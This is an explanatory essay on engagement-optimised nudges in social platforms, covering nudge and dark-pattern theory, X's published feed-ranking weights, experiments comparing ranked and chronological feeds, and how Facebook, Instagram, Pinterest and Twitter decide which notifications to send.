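# Engagement-optimised nudges in social platforms: how they work and how they differ from nudges that serve the user

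## What is a nudge, and what makes one engagement-optimised?

A nudge is a feature of how options are presented, such as their order or timing, that predictably changes behaviour while leaving every option open. Social platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube use many nudges, including the order of posts in a feed, phone alerts, and buttons that are larger than the ones beside them. A nudge is engagement-optimised when a company selected or tuned it because it raises use or purchases. Companies do this with machine learning and constant experiments on their own users. Psychologists, philosophers, courts and regulators now argue about the results.

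Two messages might reach the same phone at half past ten in the evening. One is an alert that a stranger has posted a video, which a social platform sent because its software predicted that the phone's owner would open the app. The other is a reminder to go to bed, which the owner set up after a week of short nights. Both are nudges because the owner can easily swipe them away. The alert is engagement-optimised because it came from the company's efforts to increase use of the app, whereas the reminder is part of the owner's own plan.

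### Nudges, bans, prices and arguments

The term "nudge" comes from *Nudge*, by the economist Thaler and the legal scholar Sunstein (2008). They illustrate it with a fictional director of school cafeterias, Carolyn, who rearranges the carrot sticks, French fries and desserts without changing the menu. In this invented example, consumption of many items rises or falls by as much as 25 percent. In one of the book's real cases, Schiphol Airport in Amsterdam etched the image of a housefly into its urinals, and spillage fell by 80 percent in the airport's own trials.

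Choice architecture is Thaler and Sunstein's name for how options are presented to people, including their order, the effort each one takes, and the default, which is what happens if the person does nothing. Someone always has to choose an arrangement. A cafeteria director must put some dish first, and a platform must put some post at the top of the feed, even if it simply picks the newest.

Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge. Banning junk food is not, because a ban removes an option, and neither is taxing candy, because a tax changes the price. Thaler and Sunstein draw this line using an imaginary person they call an Econ, the perfectly rational chooser of economics textbooks. An Econ buys less candy when the price goes up but ignores where it sits on the shelf, while real people respond to both. The line is a matter of degree, since candy on an obscure shelf takes more effort to find,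 and that effort acts like a higher price. Thaler and Sunstein concede this and count an arrangement as a nudge only if the added effort is small.

An argument, by contrast, gives people reasons, which they can examine and reject. Placing carrots at eye level gives a child no reason to eat them. The liberal ideal behind this contrast, as the legal scholar Yeung (2016) describes it in *‘Hypernudge’*, is a competent and informed person who deliberates, decides, and can justify the decision by reasons they endorse. Critics of nudging, including Yeung, object that many nudges bypass this process, but the objection fits some nudges better than others. *Nudge* gives the example of a Gmail feature, then still experimental, that spots the word "attachment" in an email with no file attached and prompts the sender to check. The prompt gives the sender a fact they would want to have and leads them to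 deliberate when they had not been doing so.

By definition, a nudge does not have to benefit the person nudged. Thaler and Sunstein wanted choice architects to make people better off "as judged by themselves", but that is their standard for good nudging. In their cafeteria example, one of Carolyn's options is to arrange the food to "maximize profits, period". They also observed that a software installer that preselects the standard set-up helps most users, while a pre-ticked box agreeing to marketing emails helps the seller. Magazine publishers, they noted, make renewal automatic because they know many people will keep paying for magazines they do not read.

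### Sludge and dark patterns

In *Nudge, not sludge*, Thaler (2018) gave the name "sludge" to what he called "nudging for evil". Sludge is friction that makes it harder for people to do what they want. UChicago News, reporting on the latest edition of *Nudge*, gives the example of a newspaper that lets readers subscribe with one click but makes them phone during limited hours to cancel.

It makes more sense to define sludge by its friction and treat motive separately. Thaler told the news site Quartz that sludge has two marks, "Friction and bad intentions," but his own examples do not always involve bad intentions. In the early days of 401(k) plans, the American workplace pensions, many workers failed to join even when their employer offered generous matching contributions, because enrolment was long and full of financial terminology. The forms were sludge, although an employer who offers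 to match savings is hardly trying to keep people from saving.

The term "dark pattern" came from designers. In *Dark Patterns*, a blog post asking colleagues for examples, the user-experience designer Brignull (2010) distinguished dark patterns from ordinary bad design, which comes from laziness or mistakes. He wrote that dark patterns are made with great care and a solid understanding of psychology, and that they trick people into doing things they would not otherwise do. His examples included airlines that add insurance to the basket unasked and social networks that make it hard to shrink one's circle of contacts. He left out plain scams because he was interested in the methods of respectable companies.

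Brignull now prefers the name "deceptive pattern". With lawyers he uses "deceptive or manipulative pattern" because some of these designs don't deceive anyone, as he explains in Deceptive Patterns' *A primer on design industry terminology*. Sludge and dark patterns overlap. A hidden cancel button is both, but a countdown clock for an offer that never expires is a dark pattern and not sludge, because it hurries people along without adding friction.

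### Why platforms seek time, return visits and purchases

Most large social platforms are free to use and earn their money from advertisers. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reported second-quarter revenue of $60.8 billion, of which $59.4 billion came from advertising. Advertising revenue is the number of ads shown multiplied by the average price per ad. Over the preceding year, Meta showed 14 percent more ads and charged 12 percent more for each, which together account for the 27 percent growth in its advertising revenue.

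The number of people using Meta's apps on an average day grew by only 3 percent, to 3.60 billion. Most of the additional ads therefore went to existing users, and each person was shown roughly a tenth more. A company can achieve this by showing more ads per minute or by getting users to spend more time, and the published totals do not separate the two. Either way, the advertising business depends on people visiting and staying, and Meta lists its "ability to retain or increase users and engagement levels" among the risks to its results.

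Where a platform takes a share of sales, the link to revenue is even more direct, because the platform earns a commission on every additional purchase. Narayanan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dark Patterns: Past, Present, and Future* that people who stay longer buy more, see more ads and give away more personal information, which helps a company target its ads.

### How companies measure what works

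*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), written after a workshop with participants from seven major platforms, sets out the industry's terms for measuring use. Engagement means the actions a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or time spent watching. Retention is measured for the user rather than the item, and means whether people keep choosing to come back. Typical measures are daily active users, monthly active users and the number of sessions. Engagement and retention can diverge. For example, someone who checks messages for a minute every morning counts fully towards retention but hardly at all towards watch time.

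Even counting people involves some estimation. According to Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, the company uses machine-learning models to identify which accounts belong to the same person. It puts the likely error at about 3 percent of the worldwide total, which is as large as the year's growth.

To learn whether a design change raises any of these numbers, a company runs an A/B test. It shows each of two random groups of users a different version of a page and compares what they do. Because the groups are random, any clear difference in behaviour in a large enough test comes from the design. Big services run dozens of these tests at once, on very small details. Narayanan and colleagues quote Douglas Bowman, formerly a leading visual designer at Google, on a team that could not choose between two blues and tested 41 shades.

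Tests used to decide whether to launch a feature typically last one or two weeks. To measure longer effects, companies keep a holdout group of users on an old version for months or years. The two methods can produce opposite results. Cunningham and colleagues describe a random group of Facebook users for whom the company switched off some of the ranking terms that push down clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month these users were more active than others on most measures, viewing about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active. YouTube made the opposite change, lowering the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising relative to the holdout group.

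The form of an engagement-optimised nudge therefore depends on what the company measures and for how long. In Facebook's data, clickbait did better over one month, but the filters did better over two years. The longer window was better for users here, though a company that tracks retention for two years still learns only whether people came back, not whether they were glad they did.

### From the cafeteria to the hypernudge

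Carolyn's cafeteria has one layout at a time for every child, and if it works badly for some of them, she may not find out until the end of term. Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for a nudge that software personalises and keeps revising from data.

Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. A speed hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps suggests a route to one driver, and if the driver ignores it, calculates another from the car's new position and current traffic. The driver is free to disobey in both cases. Yeung describes three loops that keep such a system up to date, all of which could apply to the late-evening alert. First, the system adjusts to the individual, so an owner who swipes away alerts at half past ten may start to get them at eight. Second, the company receives a record of the swipe, which it can store and use for other purposes. Third, the system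 adjusts to the whole population, so when millions of people begin opening alerts about a football tournament, this owner gets one too.

The other difference is scale. A speed hump affects a car or two at a time, whereas one change to Facebook's software can reach millions of people at once. Yeung cites an experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether the emotions in the posts they saw would affect what they posted.

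Yeung calls hypernudges "extremely powerful". She bases this on how the systems are built and does not measure how much they influence people. Experiments are needed to determine how strong any particular nudge is. In 2020, Narayanan and colleagues found that dark patterns tailored to individual users were still rare, presumably because companies had easier gains to make first.

A hypernudge does not have to work against anyone. Thaler's example of a good nudge is satellite navigation on a phone, and Yeung uses nearly the same example to explain the hypernudge. He considers it good because the driver decides where to go and the app only suggests routes. A feed predicts and corrects in the same way, but it works toward a measure the company wants to raise, not a goal its users have entered.

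### Optimisation without a scheming designer

Brignull describes dark patterns as the work of someone who understands psychology and uses it against the customer, and Thaler associates sludge with bad intentions. An engagement-optimised nudge can do the same harm without psychological insight or bad intentions, because a platform can select it solely for its effect on a metric.

Narayanan and colleagues illustrate this with the small "Sponsored" label that marks a search result as an advertisement. Suppose a design team tests the label in several sizes, just to tidy up the page. The smallest version gets the most clicks on ads, partly because fewer people notice that they are looking at an ad. The team keeps the version with the most clicks, as it does in every test. After a few rounds, the page misleads people, though nobody on the team intended it to. Google once changed its ad labels in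 a way that made ads harder to tell from ordinary results, then reversed the change after a public backlash. Narayanan and colleagues presume that clicks on ads had gone up. It is not known what Google's designers intended, but the effect on people searching would have been the same whatever their intent.

This means that looking for designers to blame will miss many harmful designs. The company still bears responsibility, because people chose the metric and can examine why a winning design won.

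An engagement-optimised nudge is not necessarily manipulative. A nudge is engagement-optimised because of how a company came to use it, which the company's test records can establish. Whether it is manipulative depends on how it works on the person who receives it, and philosophers disagree about the right test. For example, a platform may learn from its experiments that people open alerts about messages from close family, and send more of them. Those alerts are engagement-optimised but don't seem to manipulate anyone. A cookie banner that steers people into accepting tracking, however, can be manipulative even if it doesn't increase use or sales. Some critics Yeung discusses would also call a public-health nudge manipulative if it exploits a cognitive weakness, even for the person's own good.

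The shrunken ad label has both properties, and the bedtime reminder has neither. The alert about the stranger's video is engagement-optimised because the platform sent it on the prediction that the phone's owner would open it. If it describes the video accurately and the owner would be pleased to hear of it, it may not manipulate anyone. But if the wording suggests that a friend posted the video, the owner opens the app under a false belief.

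## How does a feed choose what to show next?

When the phone's owner opens the app, the platform's software has far more posts to choose from than anyone could read. It predicts how the owner would respond to many of them, as it did for the alert about the stranger's video, and uses the predictions to decide which to show first.

X, formerly Twitter, offers the best public view of how a feed chooses what to show. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), it is the only major social network to have released parts of its recommendation code. X published the code of its current system in January 2026 and has expanded it several times since. In the notes to the May version, X (2026) describes each step behind the default "For You" feed.

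### From millions of posts to one screen

The software first fetches the user's recent activity, such as likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts the user follows. It then gathers candidate posts from a store of recent posts by those accounts and from a search through everyone else's posts, which is how a stranger's video can reach the feed.

The search uses two neural networks. One turns the user's activity into a list of numbers, and the other turns each post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the posts with the highest totals become candidates. Suppose the lists had only two entries, one for football and one for cooking. If a football fan is (0.9, 0.1), a match report (0.8, 0.1) and a recipe (0.1, 0.9), the match report gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, and the recipe gets 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9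 = 0.18. Real lists are much longer, with 256 numbers in the small demonstration model that X released in May. The networks learn these numbers from data, so a single entry rarely has a meaning as clear as "football".

Next, the software filters the candidates. It drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user wrote or has already seen, posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, and posts containing words the user has muted.

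X then runs the remaining posts through another model, a transformer (the kind of neural network that chatbots use) that it adapted from Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. For each post, the model estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching a video, following the author and "dwelling", which means lingering on the post. Four of the actions count against a post: marking it "not interested", muting its author, blocking its author and reporting it.

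X designed the model to score each post independently of the others in the batch, so the software can store a post's score and reuse it. But the score doesn't account for the feed as a whole. Ten posts about the same plane crash might each score well, though few people would want to read all ten in a row.

The software combines the predictions into one number per post:

score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

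Here P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability that this user takes action *i* on this post, and weightᵢ is the number of points the company gives that action. Σ means the software adds up the results for all the actions. This kind of formula is called a value model. The company decides the weights, whereas the probabilities are predictions that can turn out right or wrong.

After scoring the posts, the software lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, so that one person does not fill the feed, and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. It then sorts the posts, keeps the highest, and removes any that their authors have deleted or that X has flagged as spam or violent. A separate component places the ads.

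The user's response feeds back into this process in two ways. A like or a reply joins the user's activity history, so the next request starts from different input. Engineers also retrain models of this type on records of what many users did, which changes the predictions for everyone. Yeung describes both the individual and population-wide loops in the hypernudge. However, the records cover only responses to posts that earlier versions of the software showed people, not how they would have responded to other posts.

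### How one weight can reverse the order

Suppose two posts could go at the top of someone's feed: a stranger's attack on a politician and a friend's holiday photo. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Action | Weight | Probability for the attack | Probability for the photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| "Not interested" | −10 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

The attack scores 0.05 + 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.35 and the photo scores 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.25, so the attack comes first. Now suppose the company cuts the weight on replies from 5 to 2, while the posts, the user and the predictions stay the same. The attack drops to 0.05 + 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.05 and the photo to 0.20 + 0.04 − 0.05 = 0.19, so the photo comes first. The order flips at a reply weight of 3.75, where both posts score 0.225.

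Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook made such a change in 2021, when it stopped giving any weight to predicted comments and shares for political posts.

X's real weights became public in August 2026 and have changed since. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an analysis of the latest code by an X user called Mick, gives figures for early December. According to this analysis, a like adds 0.708 points, a click 0.274, following the author 4, and copying the link to pass the post on 20. Marking a post "not interested" subtracts 55.72 points, muting the author 58.8, and reporting the post 234.

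The software multiplies each of these numbers by the predicted probability of that action, and the largest penalties belong to actions that people seldom take. If the model puts the chance of a report at one in 10,000, the post loses only about 0.02 points. But a 1 percent chance of "not interested" takes off 0.56 points, more than a 50 percent chance of a like adds.

The high value of sharing and following partly fits what platform employees told Cunningham and colleagues at their workshop. The employees thought actions requiring effort or intent, such as writing a long comment or following someone, were better for retention than quick ones. They included bookmarking among these actions, but X gives bookmarks no points, according to Mick.

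Published weights soon go out of date. Twitter released an earlier version of its algorithm in 2023, and had already updated the weights once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute analysed them in *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. In Mick's record of the current system, the penalty for "not interested" grew 29 percent, from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 in early December.

### What X has left out

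The January release contained the formula without the weights. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) points out that it also lacked the training data, the trained model and any account of how X ranks ads, although Musk had promised the code for ads as well. In May, X added the code that positions ads in the feed and a small trained model that outsiders can run. The 13 August release included the weights and made the published code roughly 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

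X still withholds a good deal. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, lists as withheld the full model's trained numbers, the auction that selects ads, and the instructions for the AI system that classifies posts. The trained numbers are probably the most serious omission for anyone who wants to know what the feed favours. Two platforms could use the same code and weights and still produce very different feeds if one's model had learned that a certain user replies to angry posts and the other's had not.

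X's technical notes on the model, *Phoenix*, describe the published code as representative of the internal version apart from some changes for scale, but outsiders cannot inspect X's servers to check.

X also writes that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", meaning rules that people write about what makes a post relevant. But the model still operates alongside many rules. Mick describes a label for posts that solicit replies, which cancels their points for predicted replies, but the public code lacks a switch needed to confirm that this rule is active. Another rule shows some new posts by accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers to strangers as a trial, at around the sixteenth place in the feed. Such rules are common. Cunningham and colleagues found that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of terms and adjustments beyond the basic weighted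 sum.

### Four things a platform can maximise

A ranking weight does not show why the company chose it. X may have raised the penalty for "not interested" to spare people posts they dislike, because a test showed the higher penalty brought more people back, or for both reasons. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can be said to maximise something.

The lowest level is the value model, which the software maximises every time it sorts a feed. It uses predictions such as the probability of a click. The next level is the launch decision. A team that wants to cut the weight on replies runs an A/B test and checks how clicks, views or some measure of quality changed. Team goals are the third level. They typically cover six to twelve months, and the company checks them against a holdout group. The top level is goals for a whole company or a large part of it, such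 as daily active users, revenue, or a smaller share of views going to rule-breaking posts.

A platform can therefore rank posts to maximise engagement even when engagement is not its final goal. A company that wants to retain users might rank posts by predicted clicks and replies only because it believes that these lead people to return. This belief is hard to check. Finding the weights that maximise retention would take many large, long experiments, and a company can test only a few of the possible combinations. Past data is more plentiful but less reliable, because people who reply a lot may also come back a lot without the replies being the reason.

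YouTube's early history shows how much the choice of measure matters. Until 2012 it maximised clicks, which rewarded misleading thumbnails even if viewers left after ten seconds. That year it switched to a combination of clicks and watch time. According to YouTube, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues, clicks fell in the short term but retention rose in the long term, so a team that judged the switch by two weeks of clicks would have rejected it.

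The objectives that large platforms publish today are mostly broad, top-level goals. Meta reports its daily users and revenue to investors. X's head of product, Keith Coleman, said in August that the company wants to create a system that people like, trust and feel is fair, Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub*. X also publishes its ranking weights, whereas YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook keep their algorithms proprietary and publish limited documentation, according to PPC Land. YouTube has said that its ranking uses predicted answers to viewer surveys, but not how much weight they get relative to watch time. Outsiders can't learn from any of this which test results lead a team to launch a change.

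Decisions about which changes to launch can shift a feed towards engagement even if nobody adjusts the ranking weights. Suppose a company wants people to find their time on its app worthwhile, and surveys them about it. Over a year, one team tests 20 changes, such as larger video previews and faster loading of the next post. Each change raises time spent by 0.5 percent and lowers the survey score by 0.2 percent. The tests are big enough to detect the extra time but not the fall in the survey score, because few users answer surveys. Each change therefore looks like an improvement, and the team launches all 20. By the end of the year, time spent has risen by about 10 percent and the survey score has fallen by about 4 percent.

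The numbers in this example are invented, but the difference in what tests can detect is real. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes seldom affect satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to measure. A holdout group shows the combined effect of a year's launches, but it would help only if the company also surveyed the people in it. Without those surveys, a team whose yearly goal is time spent will see from the holdout comparison that it met its goal, but not whether satisfaction or wellbeing changed.

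### What ranking does to use

Researchers measure the effect of ranking by comparing it with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. In an experiment it documented in 2018, Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed. After ten days, their time on the site was down by 3 percent and still falling when the test ended. Twitter has a much longer record because it kept a holdout group on the chronological feed when it introduced its ranked feed in 2016. In a 2022 paper cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Bandy and Lazovich found that people in the holdout group saw about 38 percent fewer posts per day.

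The largest public experiment took place during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta to test the feeds of Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned some users to a mostly chronological feed and left others on the usual ranked one. Over the next three months, users with the chronological feed spent on average 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram. These effects are large by industry standards. Facebook's clickbait filters had changed the number of posts viewed by only a fraction of a percent.

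The chronological feed substantially changed the mix of political posts that people saw, but Guess and colleagues detected no effect on polarisation or political opinions. Posts from untrustworthy sources also made up a 70 percent larger share of views on Facebook and a 20 percent larger share on Instagram. In Twitter's holdout group, the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8 percent higher.

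The ranked feeds in these studies also included filters and penalties for low-quality posts, so the studies compare a whole ranking system with something close to plain date order. They don't show that ranking by engagement keeps bad content out. When workshop participants looked at engagement predictions alone, many found that the highest-scoring posts tended to be of lower quality. The experiments also measured only readers. If a platform moved everybody to a chronological feed, authors would have a reason to post more often, and the feeds would change again.

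### Switching the ranking on and off

People in the Meta study were used to a ranked feed, so the study could show only the effects of turning ranking off. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of turning it on as well. The researchers ran the experiment in the summer of 2023 without X's involvement. They first asked active American users which feed they already had. About three-quarters were on the ranked feed, which was the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 85 percent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

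Switching people from the chronological feed to the ranked feed increased their use of X. Of those who switched, 82 percent used X at least as much as before, compared with 77 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The switch raised a combined index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, which is small relative to how much people differ from one another. Switching people the other way lowered the index by about 0.06 standard deviations, a change that could be due to chance.

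Several hundred participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. Posts in the ranked feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Entertainment accounts supplied 52 percent of posts in the ranked feed and 42 percent in the chronological feed, while news organisations supplied 11 and 27 percent respectively. The ranked feed also contained more posts from political activists on both sides, and conservative posts gained more from the ranking than liberal ones.

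People who moved to the ranked feed also gave more conservative answers about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. On an index of all these questions, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations. Their party allegiance and their feelings towards the other party did not change. People who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one kept the same political opinions, so switching the algorithm off did not undo its effects.

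Gauthier and colleagues trace this to the accounts people follow. Users who moved to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. At the end of the experiment, posts by conservative accounts were 60 percent more common in these users' chronological feeds than in those of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Users who switched the ranking off kept following the same accounts, so their feeds still included much of what the algorithm had introduced them to. This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes on Facebook and Instagram, where people had used ranked feeds for years before the experiment removed them.

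The explanation is plausible but not proven, because no one in the study went onto the ranked feed and then off it again. The researchers compared people who had sought out the chronological feed with people who had not, and the two groups may differ in ways the surveys missed, such as how much they like control. The part of the experiment that switched the ranked feed off had about three times as many participants as the other part, so a lack of data does not explain why switching it off had no visible effect. The political direction of the shift may be specific to X in 2023, before the company introduced its current model.

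## How does a platform decide whether to send a notification?

A feed reaches people only when they open the app, and it then has to show them something. A notification can reach them while they are cooking, working or asleep, but the platform can also choose not to send one. Before the alert at half past ten, the software had to choose the stranger's video from many possible subjects and decide whether to interrupt the phone's owner at all.

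### One alert's route through Facebook

Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, a public description last updated in March 2025, sets out the steps. Suppose the stranger's video is on Facebook. When Facebook has a recommendation for the phone's owner, such as this video, the system creates a candidate, an alert that it may or may not send. New activity by a friend or in a group also creates candidates. The system tries to remove any that the owner's settings rule out, then applies the company's integrity filters.

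At this point a comment on the owner's own post would go straight to the app's notifications tab. The system instead scores the alert about the video by its type, its similarity to other items and how well it matches what the owner tends to interact with. It then makes several predictions and decides whether to place the alert in the tab. If the owner allows push notifications, the system repeats the scoring and predictions to decide whether to send the alert to the phone too.

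The predictions include how likely the phone's owner is to click the alert, to open the Facebook app after receiving it and to react to the post behind it. The system also predicts how likely the alert is to make the owner turn off push notifications. Losing push notifications would be much worse for Facebook than one missed click, because no later alert could reach the phone.

Meta also predicts how likely the owner is to "want to receive" the alert. It lists the main inputs as the owner's past clicks on alerts of that type, the kind of device, and the time since the owner was last active and last looked at notifications. These inputs don't include answers to questions about what the owner wants, so "want" here means revealed preference, which a company infers from people's behaviour.

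Instagram's system also chooses when to send a notification. It sends most immediately but times less urgent ones for "optimal user engagement and response", according to Meta's *Instagram Notifications AI system*. Meta doesn't publish how either app weighs its predictions against each other, but engineers at several companies have described the rules they used to turn such predictions into a decision.

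### Sending to people who will click

The simplest rule is to send a notification if the predicted chance that the person will click on it passes a threshold. Instagram used this rule for a daily digest of stories (posts that disappear after a day) that people hadn't seen yet. The rule raised the share of digests that people clicked on, but Meta noticed that many digests went to people who were already using Instagram heavily and would have seen the stories anyway.

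A high click rate can therefore hide an alert that changes nothing. To find out what an alert changes, a company has to estimate its uplift, which is the difference between what a person does with the alert and what the same person would have done without it. Instagram's formula is:

uplift = Pr(active if sent) − Pr(active if not sent)

Nobody can observe both terms of this formula for one person and one alert. To get around this, Instagram's engineers ran an experiment in which the software dropped each eligible digest with 50 percent probability. As in an A/B test, comparing the two random groups showed the digest's effect. The engineers trained a neural network on the results to predict the uplift for each user.

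The system then sends a limited number of digests to the people with the highest predicted uplift. Candidates arrive throughout the day, so it can't rank them all first and instead compares each new score with the usual range of scores. To send 30 percent of the digests, for example, it sends those that score higher than 70 percent of the usual scores. Meta reports, without giving figures, that this method sent substantially fewer digests than the click rule, with no decline in engagement.

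The two rules can choose different people. Take two invented users: Ana, who opens the app almost every day, and Ben, who seldom does.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of clicking the alert | 30% | 8% |
| Chance of being active today if sent | 96% | 17% |
| Chance of being active today if not sent | 95% | 10% |
| Uplift | 1 point | 7 points |

A click rule with a threshold of 10 percent sends a notification to Ana but not Ben, while an uplift rule with a threshold of 5 percentage points sends one to Ben but not Ana.

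LinkedIn once used a rule that favoured people like Ben even more strongly. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes the rule, which divided the uplift by the chance that the person would visit without the alert. That gives about 0.01 for Ana and 0.7 for Ben.

### Whom uplift spares and whom it targets

Meta presents the uplift rule as a courtesy to people like Ana, and it is one, because she no longer gets notifications about stories she was going to watch at lunch anyway. Meta also wastes fewer notifications, so the total it sends can fall.

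The same rule means more interruptions for Ben. He may have forgotten about the app and be glad to hear that his sister has posted photos from her new flat. Or he may have decided to spend his evenings reading, and the alert has a large uplift because it breaks his resolution. The formula gives 7 points either way, because it measures how much an alert changes behaviour, and a person who stays away on purpose can look the same in the data as one who forgot.

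Pinterest's results suggest that this shift happens in practice. *Push Notifications*, Yan's overview of published systems, describes how the company estimated the activity each additional message would bring, allowing for the chance that the person would unsubscribe and how active they would be afterwards. Pinterest cut its notification volume by 6 to 24 percent, while measures of site engagement rose by 1 to 3 percent. Its core users, who had saved something on more than four of the past 28 days, got fewer emails and were about as active as before. Marginal users, active on one to three of those days, got more emails and visited more often.

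A company can therefore truthfully report that it sends fewer messages while sending more to the people who use its service least. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition*, a 2026 paper on using language models to write alerts, describes marginal users as those "whose behavior platforms most want to influence". It adds that a strategy that works on heavy users may drive marginal ones away.

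### Why a rule that ignores the future always sends

Both the click rule and the uplift rule need a threshold, which engineers usually find by trying several values in A/B tests. The reason they need one isn't immediately obvious, since an alert with even a small chance of bringing someone back might seem worth sending.

The reason is that the costs come later, when people learn to ignore the alerts or turn them off. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Should I send this notification?*, show what happens to a rule that leaves these costs out. They worked at Twitter and defined the goal as the expected total of opened notifications, with later ones counting for less:

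J = E[y₀ + γy₁ + γ²y₂ + …]

Here y is 1 if the user opens a notification and 0 if not, E stands for the average over users, and γ (gamma), which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much the future counts. If γ is 0, only the current notification matters, and sending it is always better for Twitter than holding it back, because users can only open a notification that was sent.

The uplift rule has the same flaw if its threshold is zero. Yuan and colleagues warn that sending whenever the uplift is positive will "almost surely" annoy people and reduce their use of the site in the long run.

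Instead of setting thresholds by trial and error, a platform can use reinforcement learning, a family of methods for finding the actions that bring the most total reward over a sequence of decisions. To apply it, Twitter needed a model of how an alert today affects a person's response to alerts tomorrow.

O'Brien and colleagues built their model on the "streak", the number of notifications in a row that a user has opened or ignored. Users don't see this number, unlike the streak counters that some apps display as a game. Someone who has opened the last three notifications has a streak of +3. If they ignore the next one, the streak goes to −1, not +2. In Twitter's records, people on a positive streak opened more of their notifications than usual, and people on a negative streak opened fewer. The model multiplies the predicted chance that a user will open a notification by a factor that depends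 on the streak and the type of user.

An example with invented numbers shows how this changes the decision. Suppose a user with a streak of 0 can expect to open 2.0 future notifications, after discounting, if Twitter sends nothing now. If Twitter sends a notification and the user opens it, the figure rises to 2.1, plus 1 for the open itself. If the user ignores it, the figure drops to 1.9.

For an alert with a 5 percent chance of an open, the value of sending is 0.05 × 3.1 + 0.95 × 1.9 = 1.96. That is less than 2.0, so the system holds the alert back. With a 10 percent chance, the value is 0.10 × 3.1 + 0.90 × 1.9 = 2.02, so the system sends it. The break-even point is about 8.3 percent. The planning rule still uses a threshold, but calculates it from the expected future and changes it as the person's streak changes.

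O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the streak model. A person who ignores alerts on weekdays and opens them at weekends will have long streaks of both kinds, even though no alert affected the response to the next one. The team could not use Twitter's data to separate such habits from real effects of the alerts, so they added a setting, κ (kappa), for the share of the pattern they assumed to be causal. At κ = 0, today's alert has no effect on tomorrow's response, and the rule is again to send everything.

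### What Twitter's experiment found

Twitter tested these policies on real users for 33 days, keeping each person under the same policy throughout. It compared them with its existing click rule, which had a separate threshold for each of six types of user. Some groups also had a higher daily limit on notifications. "No filtering" means Twitter sent every notification its software had selected, up to the daily limit.

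| Policy | Change in daily limit | Notifications sent | Open rate | Daily active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 0 | +16.78% | −11.97% | +0.41% |
| No filtering | +1 | +22.10% | −14.40% | +0.46% |
| No filtering | +2 | +24.95% | −15.52% | +0.50% |
| Planning, κ = 0.2 | +2 | −5.79% | +7.96% | +0.20% |
| Planning, κ = 0.4 | 0 | −13.08% | +14.48% | −0.34% |
| Planning, κ = 0.6 | +1 | −12.65% | +14.72% | −0.22% |

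The planning policy with κ = 0.2 beat the click rule on every measure in the table, and O'Brien and colleagues present it as the best of their learned policies. Twitter sent 6 percent fewer notifications under this policy, but multiplying the number sent by the open rate shows that people opened roughly 2 percent more in total. Without filtering, Twitter sent 17 percent more notifications and got about 3 percent more opens.

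But the policies that sent everything had the most daily active users, and the number grew each time the limit increased. A manager who looked only at daily active users would have switched the filter off. This measure favours sending because anyone who opens a notification counts as active that day.

The case for sending fewer notifications rested on the higher open rate and on expected long-term effects. Twitter also tracked how many people kept notifications enabled. Without filtering, that number seemed to fall slightly as the limit rose, but the changes were at most 0.1 percent in either direction and could have been due to chance. People rarely change this setting, so 33 days may be too short for a decline to show.

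The experiment doesn't show the best value of κ either, because the three planning groups also had different daily limits. O'Brien and colleagues point out that even a perfect count of future opens wouldn't measure the real goal, since people can open a notification and get nothing from it.

### Facebook's year with fewer notifications

In a much longer test, Facebook filtered one group's notifications for more than a year so that people received only those it considered relevant. Their time on Facebook fell at first, but after a year they were spending more time there than the control group.

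Meta's analytics team published the result in 2022. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites it as one of the uncommon cases in which an early effect reverses. The paper came from a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom did not consider reversals a widespread problem. A review of 200 A/B tests at Netflix found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95 percent of the time. The participants also suspected that companies publish reversals more often because they make better stories.

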